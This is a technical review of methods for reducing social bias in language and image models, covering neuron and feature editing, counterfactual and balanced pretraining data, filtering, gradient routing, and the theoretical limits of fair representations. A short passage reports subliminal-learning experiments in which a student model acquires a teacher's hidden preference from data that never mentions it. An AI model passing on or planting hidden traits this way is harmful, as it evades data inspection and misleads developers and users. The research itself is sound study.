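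On a fill-in-the-pronoun version of WinoBias, the second version reduced the difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical choices from 25.3 to 1.0 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B. On StereoSet's gender questions, the same model's stereotype score fell only from 77.3 to 69.8. The edited neurons are the inputs to the last layer, which turns the final vector into word probabilities. The earlier layers are unchanged, so a developer who attaches a new head to the unedited vector gets the original associations back.

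Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, edit the weights of the earlier layers too. Their method starts from sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could":

1. Calculate how training would change every weight if the missing word were "she", and again if it were "he".
2. Subtract one set of changes from the other, which cancels whatever has nothing to do with gender.
3. Train a small network to compress the changes for the correct word into a single number h and to reconstruct the difference from it. In their experiments h is close to 1 for one gender and −1 for the other.
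4. Pick a value of h, have the network turn it into a change for every weight, and add a multiple of that change to the model.

Drechsel and Herbold leave the layer that predicts words out of their edit, so that the edit has to affect the rest of the model. Like unlearning, the edit permanently changes the model's weights.

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector x as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once:

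x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + error

Each vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present, and b is a constant. A person can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it. The SHIFT method finds the features that most affect a classifier's decisions, has a person identify which ones are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to zero whenever the model runs.

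Marks and colleagues tested their method on an extreme version of the biographies dataset. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the job perfectly. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's job 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers found 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, many of them related to gender. Removing these 55 raised the match with the job to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

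*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds such features by training a sparse linear classifier on them, which takes less time than SHIFT and removes fewer features. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked whether removing features can weaken stereotypes without deleting group information. They reduced stereotypes linking professions to race and gender in Gemma-2 9B, and the model could still recognise which groups names belong to. Choosing features by their effect on the output worked best for stereotypes about professions, while choosing them by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education.

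### Probing and retraining afterwards

A balanced answer is weak evidence that a model has unlearned a stereotype. FACU reduced the stereotyped answer's probability in Llama from 0.78 to 0.53 on average, which corresponds to a drop of about 1.15 in log-odds. A change in the last layer alone could produce this shift and leave the association intact in the layers below. The frozen-model experiment shows that FACU did alter the vectors, but Arzaghi and colleagues did not train a probe to check whether the association remained. The evidence for BiasUnlearn also comes from the model's outputs.

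*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) trains a probe to distinguish stereotypical from anti-stereotypical answers by their internal vectors, and uses it during unlearning with a method that acts on those vectors. It judges success by which answer the model gives the highest probability, not with the probe. The share of stereotypical answers fell only from 52.7% to 47.7%, so there is less change in behaviour to explain.

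Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, did measure the vectors afterwards. They fine-tuned models to make the same predictions for prompts that differ only in the group mentioned, such as a young woman or a young man who works in a hospital. Their loss is the average divergence of each group's predictions from the mean of all the groups:

loss = (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

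The training loss reaches zero when all the predictions agree and cannot go lower, so it has no built-in tendency to overshoot. In BERT, the CrowS-Pairs score for gender fell from 58.0 to exactly 50. On SEAT, a version of WEAT for sentence vectors, the method gave the lowest effect sizes of the methods compared, for both gender and race. The SEAT result is better evidence of a change in the representations than output scores are. But a classifier can still recover the stereotypes when one measure looks neutral, as Gonen and Goldberg showed for word vectors.

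After removing the 55 features, Marks and colleagues retrained the classifier on the male professors and female nurses, a demanding test because the classifier could have relearned gender from this data. Its answers on the balanced set then matched gender only 52.0% of the time and the job 93.1% of the time. Accuracy in the worst group (a pairing of gender and job, such as male nurses) was 89.0%, compared with 91.9% for a classifier trained on balanced data. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, much of the bias returned after they retrained the head.

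The test doesn't show that all gender information was removed. In the retraining data, job and gender both predict the correct answer perfectly, so the classifier can answer correctly from the job alone once gender is no longer the easier cue. The autoencoders also fail to capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the vectors, and SHIFT cannot remove gender information from that part.

The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is also too easy. Removing only the ten features found immediately after the model's word vectors gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76% for removing all 55 features without retraining. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training text and using an early layer of the model gave 93.7% and 89.2%, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. On this dataset, SHIFT seems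 to have much the same effect as deleting these words. It is uncertain whether it would work as well on a stereotype that can't be identified from a short list of words, such as a link between caring work and low pay.

The direct test of changes to the weights is to continue training and measure the bias again. Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned models after FACU and reported the fairness of the decisions, but not whether the gap between "women" and "men" had reopened. A company that adapts a debiased model to its own data does the same kind of fine-tuning, so it has good reason to measure its bias again afterwards.

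## Can bias be kept out during pretraining?

Erasure and unlearning start from a model that has already learned stereotypes. A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead change the training text, the objective, or how training updates the weights, so that the model learns fewer stereotypes. Testing this takes a lot of compute because every variant needs its own pretraining run, so most experiments have used models far smaller than today's chat assistants.

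### Why predicting words produces stereotypes

Language models learn by predicting the next word, or a hidden one, and the loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to it. Suppose that in the training text "The nurse said that" continues with "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. Ignoring all other continuations, a model that gives "she" the probability p has an average loss of

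L(p) = −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, a model that gives "she" a probability of p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where it is 0.33. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of "she" is p − 0.9, so training raises the probability of "she" until it matches its frequency in the text. This can happen even if no sentence in the data is hostile or says anything about women in general.

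*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) counted how often each term was masculine or feminine in the training data of speech translation models. The data's overall masculine skew clearly influenced the models, but none of them closely followed the counts for individual terms. One likely reason is that words share weights, so a job title the model has rarely seen can take on the gender lean of similar titles. If so, correcting the counts for a list of job titles may not be enough to keep bias out.

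The training objective affects bias, as does the text. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained pairs of models on the same data, one to fill in hidden words and the other to predict the next word. The models that filled in hidden words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often, though both kinds leaned strongly towards male ones. Part of the difference may come from the test, which had the hidden-word models fill in a pronoun and the next-word models rank whole sentences.

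### When gender bias forms

To find out when these associations appear, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (*The Birth of Bias*, 2022) trained a small language model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and saved copies of it throughout training. The model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. For each copy, they trained a linear classifier on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter the network, to distinguish words like "daughter" from words like "son". The classifier was about 85% accurate after the model's first pass through the text and 93% after the third.

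Early in training, the gender information was spread over many coordinates. Most of it then became concentrated in a single coordinate. The accuracy of a classifier that used only this coordinate started at chance and reached about 90% after four passes. The coordinate mainly separated female words from all the others, while information about male words stayed spread over the rest of the vector.

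Van der Wal and colleagues measured bias for 54 occupations with sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar". They compared the network's final vector for each sentence with its vectors for the same sentence about "a man" and "a woman". The bias is the average similarity to the "man" version minus the average similarity to the "woman" version. It fluctuated widely during the first pass through the training text, settled at around 0.3 in the second half of that pass, and stayed there for the other 39 passes. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the text, became associated with women sooner than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times.

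In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) saw a similar pattern in a small BERT-like model. The model acquired most of its bias early in training, while its language ability improved more gradually.

Van der Wal and colleagues then tested whether the input embeddings cause the bias in the final vectors. They edited only the embeddings, using iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly removes the direction that best predicts gender. Three rounds greatly reduced the bias in the finished model and hardly affected its ability to predict text. The edit worked much less well on the copy saved after one pass, when gender was less concentrated. A single round reduced the female lean of the embeddings for words like "nurse" but increased the male lean of those for words like "engineer".

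The edit shows that the later layers depend on gender information in the embeddings. But the researchers edited saved copies and did not train them further, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would relearn the association. Lu and colleagues removed the gender component from their coreference system's word vectors before training, and the system relearned the association.

### Rewriting the text before training

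If the association comes from unequal counts in the training text, a developer can equalise them before training. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) pretrained the 334-million-parameter BERT Large from scratch on Wikipedia text. For every sentence that contained a gendered word from a list, they added a counterfactual (gender-swapped) copy. They also tested a different remedy, which was to train the published BERT for another 100,000 steps with more dropout.

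They then trained the models on three tasks. For coreference and sentence similarity, they correlated the models' preference for female words with the share of women in each occupation. For the biographies, they measured how steeply the true positive rate gap rises with that share. A fourth test, DisCo, needs no task training. The model completes sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college", and the score is the number of completions that appear significantly more often with one gender.

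| Measure (0 is best) | Published BERT | More dropout | Counterfactual pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sentence similarity, correlation | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Biographies, slope | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| DisCo, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, first names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Counterfactual pretraining helped with coreference and sentence similarity but not with the biographies. The amount of task data may explain the difference. It may also explain why Kaneko and colleagues' debiasing lasted best on the small sentence-similarity dataset. Webster and colleagues tracked bias during fine-tuning only on sentence similarity, where it stayed lower than in the published model.

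The coreference result is more informative about the representations because Webster and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a small new network on top of it, using ordinary task data. The lower correlation must therefore come from the encoder. In ALBERT Large, a smaller model, counterfactual pretraining reduced the coreference correlation even more, from 0.50 to 0.12. But the DisCo score for names rose from 3.1 to 3.7, so the intrinsic and extrinsic measures disagreed again.

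Counterfactual pretraining hardly changed accuracy, while extra dropout lowered it from 0.93 to 0.88 on coreference. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found that dropout did not make gender harder to extract from BERT, so the lower scores in the table do not mean that the group information was removed.

First names were not on the swap list, which explains why the name score barely changed. In a follow-up, Webster and colleagues continued pretraining a published BERT on text in which they replaced names beginning with A to M with names of a random gender. The score for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2, and the score for the unswapped names, beginning with N to Z, fell from 2.5 to 2.0. The method therefore has some effect on names outside its list, but a much smaller one.

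Swapping words from a list also produces bad grammar, because "her" can correspond to "his" or "him". One rule-based tool turned "her friends cheek" into "him friends cheek". Therefore, in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained a model to do the rewriting. They paid crowd workers to produce 98,583 examples in which a person's gender, race or age changes and the rest of the text changes to match. In one example, a passage about Queen Victoria becomes one about a King Victor.

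Qian and colleagues used this model to rewrite RoBERTa's training text. In each stretch of 256 word fragments, the model picked a demographic term at random and replaced it with one for another group. It did not change words such as "surgeon" and "pink", because the researchers wanted to break their association with gender. They then pretrained FairBERTa on the rewritten text, once with 16 GB and once with 160 GB. For comparison, they trained their own RoBERTa on the original 16 GB but used the published model for the larger size, so the 16 GB comparison is better controlled.

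At that size, the share of WEAT-type tests showing a significant association fell from 53.5% to 40.0%. On HolisticBias, which compares the likelihoods a model assigns to sentences about different groups, the share of gender comparisons with significant differences fell from 36.1% to 19.9%. The score on CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is neutral, stayed at 55.0 for race and rose from 50.6 to 63.2 for age. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is hard to rewrite because people express it in many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago".

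They also fine-tuned the models on five language-understanding tasks and counted how many predictions changed when the rewriting model altered the demographic terms in a test example. Lower is better:

| Pretrained model | Original task data | Rewritten task data |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 4.75% | 4.08% |
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 4.25% | 3.39% |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 4.66% | 3.23% |
| FairBERTa, 160 GB | 3.57% | 3.19% |

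Rewriting the task data lowered the score in every row. Rewriting the pretraining text lowered it at both sizes, whichever task data the researchers used, and average accuracy stayed about the same. Qian and colleagues conclude that the two effects are additive. That fits the 16 GB models, but at 160 GB rewriting the pretraining text made almost no difference once the task data had been rewritten (3.23% against 3.19%). The differences are also small. Every score on the sentiment task is a multiple of about 0.51 points, which implies that changing one prediction among roughly 196 moves the score by half a point. The same model rewrote both the training text and the test examples, so FairBERTa may do better on that model's rewrites than on ones written by people.

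### Changing part of a training run

Two pretrained models are difficult to compare if they were trained on different text in a different order. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, avoided this problem with a set of models whose training data and order are public. For models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 7% of training from a saved copy, using the same text but changing masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% with the same change.

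Models of every size gave fewer stereotypical answers on WinoBias, the coreference test with two occupations. The largest model went from favouring stereotypical pronouns to favouring anti-stereotypical ones. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The models became only slightly worse at predicting text in general.

However, the intervention removes "he" almost entirely instead of balancing the text, so a model may simply learn to prefer "she". On a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, a model that always chose "she" would give the stereotypical answer exactly half the time, as would a model without stereotypes. A preference for "she" can't explain why the largest model went past the halfway point, but it could explain some of the improvement in the others.

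Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran a more targeted version on OLMo 2, another model with public training data. They picked WinoBias sentences that the model got right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other. Then they found training documents that mentioned the occupations in those sentences and swapped the stereotypical pronouns for the opposite ones. They retrained the 1-billion-parameter model on 500 steps of this text and the 7-billion-parameter model on 150 steps, all early in pretraining.

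The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences narrowed in both models, for both male and female occupations. Because the swaps went in both directions, a general preference for one pronoun is a less likely explanation. Nadkarni and colleagues also retrained the models on the original text several times, since even identical runs gave slightly different results. Some bias remained after the swap, so the pronouns in that stretch of text were not its only source. The researchers did not continue pretraining on unmodified text afterwards, which might well have restored the bias that the swap removed.

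Together, the two experiments show that pronoun counts affect gender bias both early and late in training, so even if the bias forms early, later text can still change it.

### Balancing images and captions

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained over 150 versions of CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text, which learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They distinguished imbalance in prevalence, as when 80% of the people pictured are men, from imbalance in association, as when a larger share of the men than of the women are pilots.

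Suppose a dataset shows 50 men, 20 of them pilots, and 50 women, five of them pilots. Prevalence is balanced, but the association is 20/50 − 5/50 = 0.3. Deleting 15 male pilots leaves five pilots of each gender, but now only 35 men to 50 women. To balance prevalence as well, one must also delete 15 women who are not pilots. With many occupations and overlapping groups, an algorithm has to find the deletions. Theirs gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1, the chance of keeping it, such that for every group k and occupation r

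|E[q(s_k − π_k)y_r]| ≤ ε

Here s_k is 1 if the example shows someone from the group, π_k is the developer's target share for that group, y_r is 1 if the example shows the occupation, and ε is a small tolerance. A corresponding condition without y_r controls prevalence. The algorithm could satisfy both conditions while keeping about 90% of the data.

To test how quickly a model gains and loses bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched between the original and the balanced data partway through training on a billion image–caption pairs. The model's general preference for "man" or "woman" when labelling unrelated pictures depended on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Its associations between gender and occupations changed gradually and depended on the total time spent on balanced data, regardless of the order. Fine-tuning a finished model on balanced data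 can therefore quickly correct the general preference but not the occupational associations, and they recommend using balanced data from the start.

Even then, much of the association remained. SigLIP, a newer model of the same type, was shown one man and one woman and asked to pick out, for example, the nurse. The largest gender gap for any occupation fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on a second, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third.

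Proxies may account for part of the remaining bias. A model can link pilots to men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers also tried removing the correlation between gender and a list of such proxies, including "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced the general preference for one gender but worsened the occupational associations, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

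Balancing weakened stereotyped associations but did not significantly change how well the models could tell men from women. The models still encoded gender, which is useful for captions that mention a "mother" or a "father", but a later task can also use that gender information.

Balancing also improved image classification but worsened the matching of images and captions, largely because it removed pictures of people. Both improved slightly in SigLIP, which was trained on better-filtered data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough to make a model behave fairly in later tasks.

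### What a filter can find

Developers already filter web text before pretraining, mainly for quality and offensive content. The filters that need the least computation check only the web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one that blocks 4.6 million domains and scores the words in each remaining address by severity. Other filters check the text itself. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how the makers of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, discarded every page containing any word on a list of obscene terms. Developers can also score each sentence or page with a toxicity classifier and remove everything above a threshold.

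A blocklist like C4's removes any page that contains even one listed word. This can remove sexual health advice along with pornography, and an essay about a slur along with the abuse it criticises. A group whose ordinary vocabulary overlaps with the list will lose more of its text than other groups, so the model will have fewer harmless examples to learn about that group from.

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether removing toxic text also reduces stereotypes. They pretrained their small model on 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar text, in which classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences clearly lowered the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet bias scores and slightly harmed the model's language ability. As a control, they instead removed the same number of non-toxic sentences. Language ability fell by a similar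 amount, but bias fell less, so having less data does not fully explain the improvement.

They used a similar control for counterfactual augmentation. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term enlarged the text by about 59% and clearly reduced bias. Duplicating an equal number of random sentences reduced it only slightly.

Filtering out offensive text can help with stereotypes that people express as insults, but most text that links women to nursing contains nothing offensive. Suppose a corpus has a million sentences in which a pronoun refers to a nurse, and 900,000 of them use "she" or "her". Nothing in "The nurse parked her car" would lead a classifier to remove it, because the stereotype lies in the proportion of pronouns across the corpus. Balancing the pronouns by deletion would mean discarding 800,000 of these sentences, almost all harmless and true. The developer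 would then have to do the same for every other combination of group and trait, and for proxies as well.

Filtering pretraining data is better suited to weapon-building instructions than to stereotypes. The instructions appear in a limited number of documents that a reader can recognise, and a model that never sees those documents has less to learn from. For stereotypes, swapping or reweighting sentences is more practical because it preserves most of the text, but it works only for the groups and words the developer thought to include.

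### When toxic data makes a model easier to correct

Filtering can also make later detoxification harder. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) pretrained models with varying amounts of toxic text and then applied several detoxification methods. Models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first but were easier to detoxify. They were also better at recognising toxicity, and their representations of it were less entangled with other features.

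A simple calculation suggests why entanglement matters. Suppose a model represents toxicity along one direction and medical vocabulary along another. Removing the toxic direction also removes 0.6² = 36% of the squared length of the medical one if the cosine between them is 0.6, but only 1% if it is 0.1. Removing toxicity can therefore do less damage to a model that has seen enough toxic text to represent it distinctly.

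The toxicity results are compatible with those of Trhlik and colleagues, who measured stereotypes immediately after pretraining, because the toxicity experiments also measured the effect of later correction. A developer who plans no such correction has more reason to filter the pretraining data. Including toxic data also helps only up to a point, since too much can make toxicity harder to steer.

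It is uncertain whether the same holds for stereotypes, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* leaves features other than toxicity to future work. Sun and colleagues' results give some reason to think it does, because their chat model gave less biased answers when it represented race more clearly. But an association between "nurse" and "she" is harder to isolate than toxic language, because the model needs both words constantly.

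### Confining gender to chosen parameters

Another approach is to let the model learn about gender but control where it stores the information. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to do this by blocking some of the updates during training. For a layer's output h, it can be written as

h → m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h)

The "stop" function passes the value on unchanged but blocks the gradient. Each coordinate has its own mask m, which the developer chooses according to the data. When m is 1, the example updates the weights behind that coordinate as usual. When m is 0, the coordinate still contributes to the prediction, but the example cannot change those weights through it.

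For gender, a developer could set m to 1 only for ten reserved coordinates when a sentence contains a gendered word, and to 1 for every coordinate otherwise. After training, the developer could delete the reserved coordinates for a hiring tool and keep them for a translation system. Gender-neutral GloVe is an earlier version of this idea that reserves one coordinate of each word vector for gender.

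It is hard to decide which sentences to route. A sentence that describes nurses as gentle contains no gendered word, so it would update the whole network. If other sentences describe women as gentle, the model can still connect nurses and women through the shared trait. Gonen and Goldberg found this kind of leftover bias in gender-neutral GloVe, where words with the same stereotypical gender still clustered together. A small reserved area also may not be enough, since the gender coordinate in the LSTM that van der Wal and colleagues studied held mostly information about female words.

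### Text written by other models

Some training text now comes from other language models, which can pass on their own biases. For example, a model trained on the model-written stories that Le Jeune and colleagues collected could learn to link Jewish characters with finance because the stories often pair them, as it would from human text.

Rewriting text with a model carries the same risk. Besides deleting toxic sentences, Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite them without the toxicity. The rewriting reduced bias surprisingly little. They suggest this may be because the rewritten sentences introduced Llama's own style and biases.

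Bias may also enter a model through training data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, which didn't mention cats. The student sometimes became fond of cats too, giving answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Gemma model.

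If a stereotype could pass between models in the same way, neither a filter nor a pronoun count would detect it in the data. But these experiments concern fine-tuning on one teacher's output, not pretraining on mixed text from many sources, and a preference for cats is not a social stereotype. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small matrices added to the original weights. If that is right, ordinary pretraining, which updates all the weights, may be much less susceptible.

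### What a decisive experiment would need

To establish whether changing pretraining keeps bias out of later tasks, an experiment would have to combine elements that researchers have so far mostly used separately:

1. Pretrain several models from scratch with the same architecture, the same amount of text and the same order. One gets the original text, one gets rebalanced text, and one gets a control such as randomly duplicated sentences.
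2. Repeat each pretraining run with several random seeds. Webster and colleagues repeated only the task training, so their error margins leave out the variation between pretraining runs.
3. Probe every model for encoded group information and, separately, for stereotyped associations.
4. Adapt every model to several tasks by prompting, by training a new head on a frozen encoder and by full fine-tuning.
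5. Use both biased and balanced task data, in small and large amounts, and measure the gaps in the decisions as well as accuracy.

The fifth step matters because clean pretraining may help only when task data is scarce or balanced. Including a model without general pretraining would also be useful, because it shows how much bias the task data produces by itself. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) made this comparison for a model that assesses emergency patients. On one measure of gender disparity, a model with general pretraining scored 1.01% and one trained only on hospital data scored 0.37%, with confidence intervals that just touch. The paper attributes most of the disparity to the clinical data. If so, cleaner pretraining would do little to reduce it on that task.

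The main experiments compare as follows:

| Models | Scale | Pretraining changed | Matched control | Bias after task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with swapped text (2020) | 334 million parameters | All | No, published model | Three tasks |
| FairBERTa (2022) | Up to 160 GB of text | All | At 16 GB only | Five tasks |
| Pythia (2023) | Up to 6.9 billion parameters | Last 7% or 21% | Yes | Not measured |
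| CLIP (2024) | About 100 million parameters per encoder | All or part | Yes | Not measured |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | 1 and 7 billion parameters | 500 or 150 steps | Yes | Not measured |
| BabyLM (2026) | 100 million words of text | All | Yes, with extra controls | Not measured |

The FairBERTa study comes closest in design because Qian and colleagues varied both the pretraining data and the task data. Of the two recent language-model studies, Nadkarni and colleagues used the larger models but changed only a short part of training, while Trhlik and colleagues changed all of training but used a very small model. Both studies measured bias only in the pretrained models' outputs and did not probe the models' representations or train them for a task.

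Compute is less of an obstacle at the smaller scale. One of Trhlik and colleagues' pretraining runs takes just over 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so four versions of the text with five seeds each would need roughly 600. The small model also responded to existing debiasing methods much as BERT did, with a correlation of 0.98. That figure somewhat overstates the match, because it comes from a technique that looks for the weighting of bias and performance that maximises agreement between the two models, and the comparison covers only a handful of methods. Trhlik and colleagues also warn that such small models are too limited in language understanding for demanding tests of downstream bias, so any method that works on them would still need testing on a larger model.

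## What does removing group information cost, and what can it never guarantee?

A bank, a hospital and an employer can all build on the same encoder, and its developer cannot control how they use it. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed splitting the work between two parties. An impartial party converts each person's data into a representation that hides group membership and keeps as much other information as possible. A vendor receives only that representation and can train any classifier on it. If this works, nobody has to supervise the vendors, because every classifier trained on the representation is fair.

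Part of this promise holds exactly. Suppose the representation Z is statistically independent of gender, so that women and men have the same distribution of vectors. Then for any classifier f that uses Z alone,

P(f(Z) = 1 | woman) = P(f(Z) = 1 | man)

If a representation Z is independent of gender, a vendor that uses only Z will select women and men at equal rates, which is called demographic parity. This holds whether the vendor trains a linear head or a neural network, and even if it wants to discriminate. But a vendor that also sees names can infer gender from them, and equal selection rates do not guarantee that the people selected are qualified. Suppose half of the women and half of the men are qualified, and Z is +1 for qualified men and unqualified women and −1 for everyone else. Half of each group has +1, so Z is independent of gender, but a vendor that selects everyone with +1 takes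 all of the qualified men and none of the qualified women.

### The price in errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that when two groups' base rates differ, a classifier that selects both groups at the same rate must make at least a certain amount of error. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label, such as "qualified". Let p_m and p_w be the base rates of men and women, r their shared selection rate, and e_m and e_w their error rates.

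Within a group, the error rate is at least the distance between the base rate and the selection rate. If 60% of men are qualified and the classifier selects 45% of them, it must be rejecting qualified men who make up at least 15% of all men. The triangle inequality then gives

|p_m − p_w| ≤ |p_m − r| + |r − p_w| ≤ e_m + e_w

With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.3, however good the classifier is. The selection rate determines which group bears the errors:

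| Share of each group selected | Lowest possible error, men | Lowest possible error, women | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 45% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

At least one group has an error rate of 15% or more, but overall accuracy can still be high. If men make up 90% of the applicants, selecting 60% of each group can give an overall error rate of 3%, with every error made on women.

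The bound applies to any classifier with equal selection rates, including one trained on the raw data. A cleaned representation imposes the bound on everyone who uses it. Allowing the selection rates to differ lowers the bound. If they differ by 0.1, the same argument gives a minimum of 0.2.

A vendor might want equalized odds as well. A group's selection rate is pT + (1 − p)F, where T is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. If T, F and the selection rate are all equal across groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

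(0.6 − 0.3)(T − F) = 0

so T = F. The classifier then selects unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which is no better than drawing lots. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved this for whole representations. If base rates differ and the vectors have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and within each outcome, then they contain no information about the outcome.

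Here too, allowing a little unfairness makes some accuracy possible. If the groups have equal true and false positive rates but their selection rates differ by 6 points, T − F can be as high as 0.06 / 0.3, or 20 points. Matsui Smola and Smola trained three established kinds of fair encoder on data about income and reoffending. All of them stayed within the limit, as they had to, but most fell well short of the best trade-off it allows.

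They also proved that no finite list of fairness criteria can guarantee that two groups' data have the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the groups can meet every criterion on the list and still fail another.

### When the recorded labels are biased

These results count errors against the recorded labels. Suppose that 45% of each group is actually qualified, but prejudiced raters have labelled some unqualified men as qualified and some qualified women as unqualified, so that 60% of men and 30% of women are recorded as qualified. A classifier that selects exactly the qualified people makes no real mistakes, but it disagrees with the records on at least 15% of each group. The bound is still correct, but in this example it measures the prejudice in the labels, so it isn't a reason to reject equal selection rates.

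Base rates can differ between groups even when the records are unbiased. A group may have fewer qualified members because schools turned its members away years earlier. The labels are then accurate, and equal selection rates do produce errors, though an employer may decide to accept those errors to remedy the earlier exclusion. Biased and accurate records look the same, so telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as a measure of performance that does not depend on the same raters.

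### New applicants and new tasks

A representation that is independent of group membership in one population may not be in another. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues showed in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) that independence cannot hold under every change in the population. Suppose a representation records only whether an applicant has a steady job, and half of the women and half of the men in the designer's data have one. At one bank branch, 80% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have steady jobs. A lender that accepts exactly the applicants with steady jobs would accept men there at twice the rate of women.

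Any representation that allows a decision other than "yes to all" or "no to all" can violate demographic parity when the population changes. To prove this, Lechner and colleagues construct a population in which the classifier accepts every member of one group and rejects every member of the other. In their example, a designer has data on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a branch receives 80 and 37 applicants from the two groups. Parity is no longer guaranteed if the women or men who apply to the branch differ from those in the designer's data. A change in group sizes alone would do no harm, because demographic parity compares the acceptance rates within each group.

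The proof describes the worst case, and small changes have limited effects. If the distribution of vectors shifts by at most 5 percentage points in each group, the groups' selection rates can differ by at most 10 points. A developer who knows the population and expects it to change little can therefore still offer a useful approximate guarantee.

A representation that guarantees equalized odds on one task can lose that guarantee on a new task, even if the same people apply. Suppose a bank and an engineering firm use the same encoder. Among people who would repay a loan, 60% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified engineers. If the encoder lets the firm identify engineers accurately, the bank can use the firm's classifier to lend only to engineers. The bank's true positive rate is then 60% for men and 30% for women, which violates equalized odds. Lechner and colleagues prove that no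 representation can both allow perfect accuracy on two such tasks and guarantee equalized odds for every classifier on both. The exceptions are tasks with equal base rates in the two groups, and tasks whose answers are identical or exact opposites.

A bank would need an unusual motive to lend only to engineers, and a bank that predicts repayment perfectly satisfies equalized odds. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible vendor, but it allows good results with well-meaning ones. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) reported fair and useful predictions on new tasks. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives approximate guarantees on several measures of group fairness for unknown tasks, and exact guarantees only where the impossibility theorems place no restriction.

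### Why deleting names and pronouns is not enough

Removing the explicit group label is much easier than achieving independence from group membership, and it leaves proxies for the label in place. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call these proxies "redundant encodings" of group membership. One of their examples is a tracking network that sorted people into 66 market segments based on their browsing, location and shopping. A credit card company used these segments to decide what to offer them. Such a system can steer members of a minority towards worse offers without recording anyone's race.

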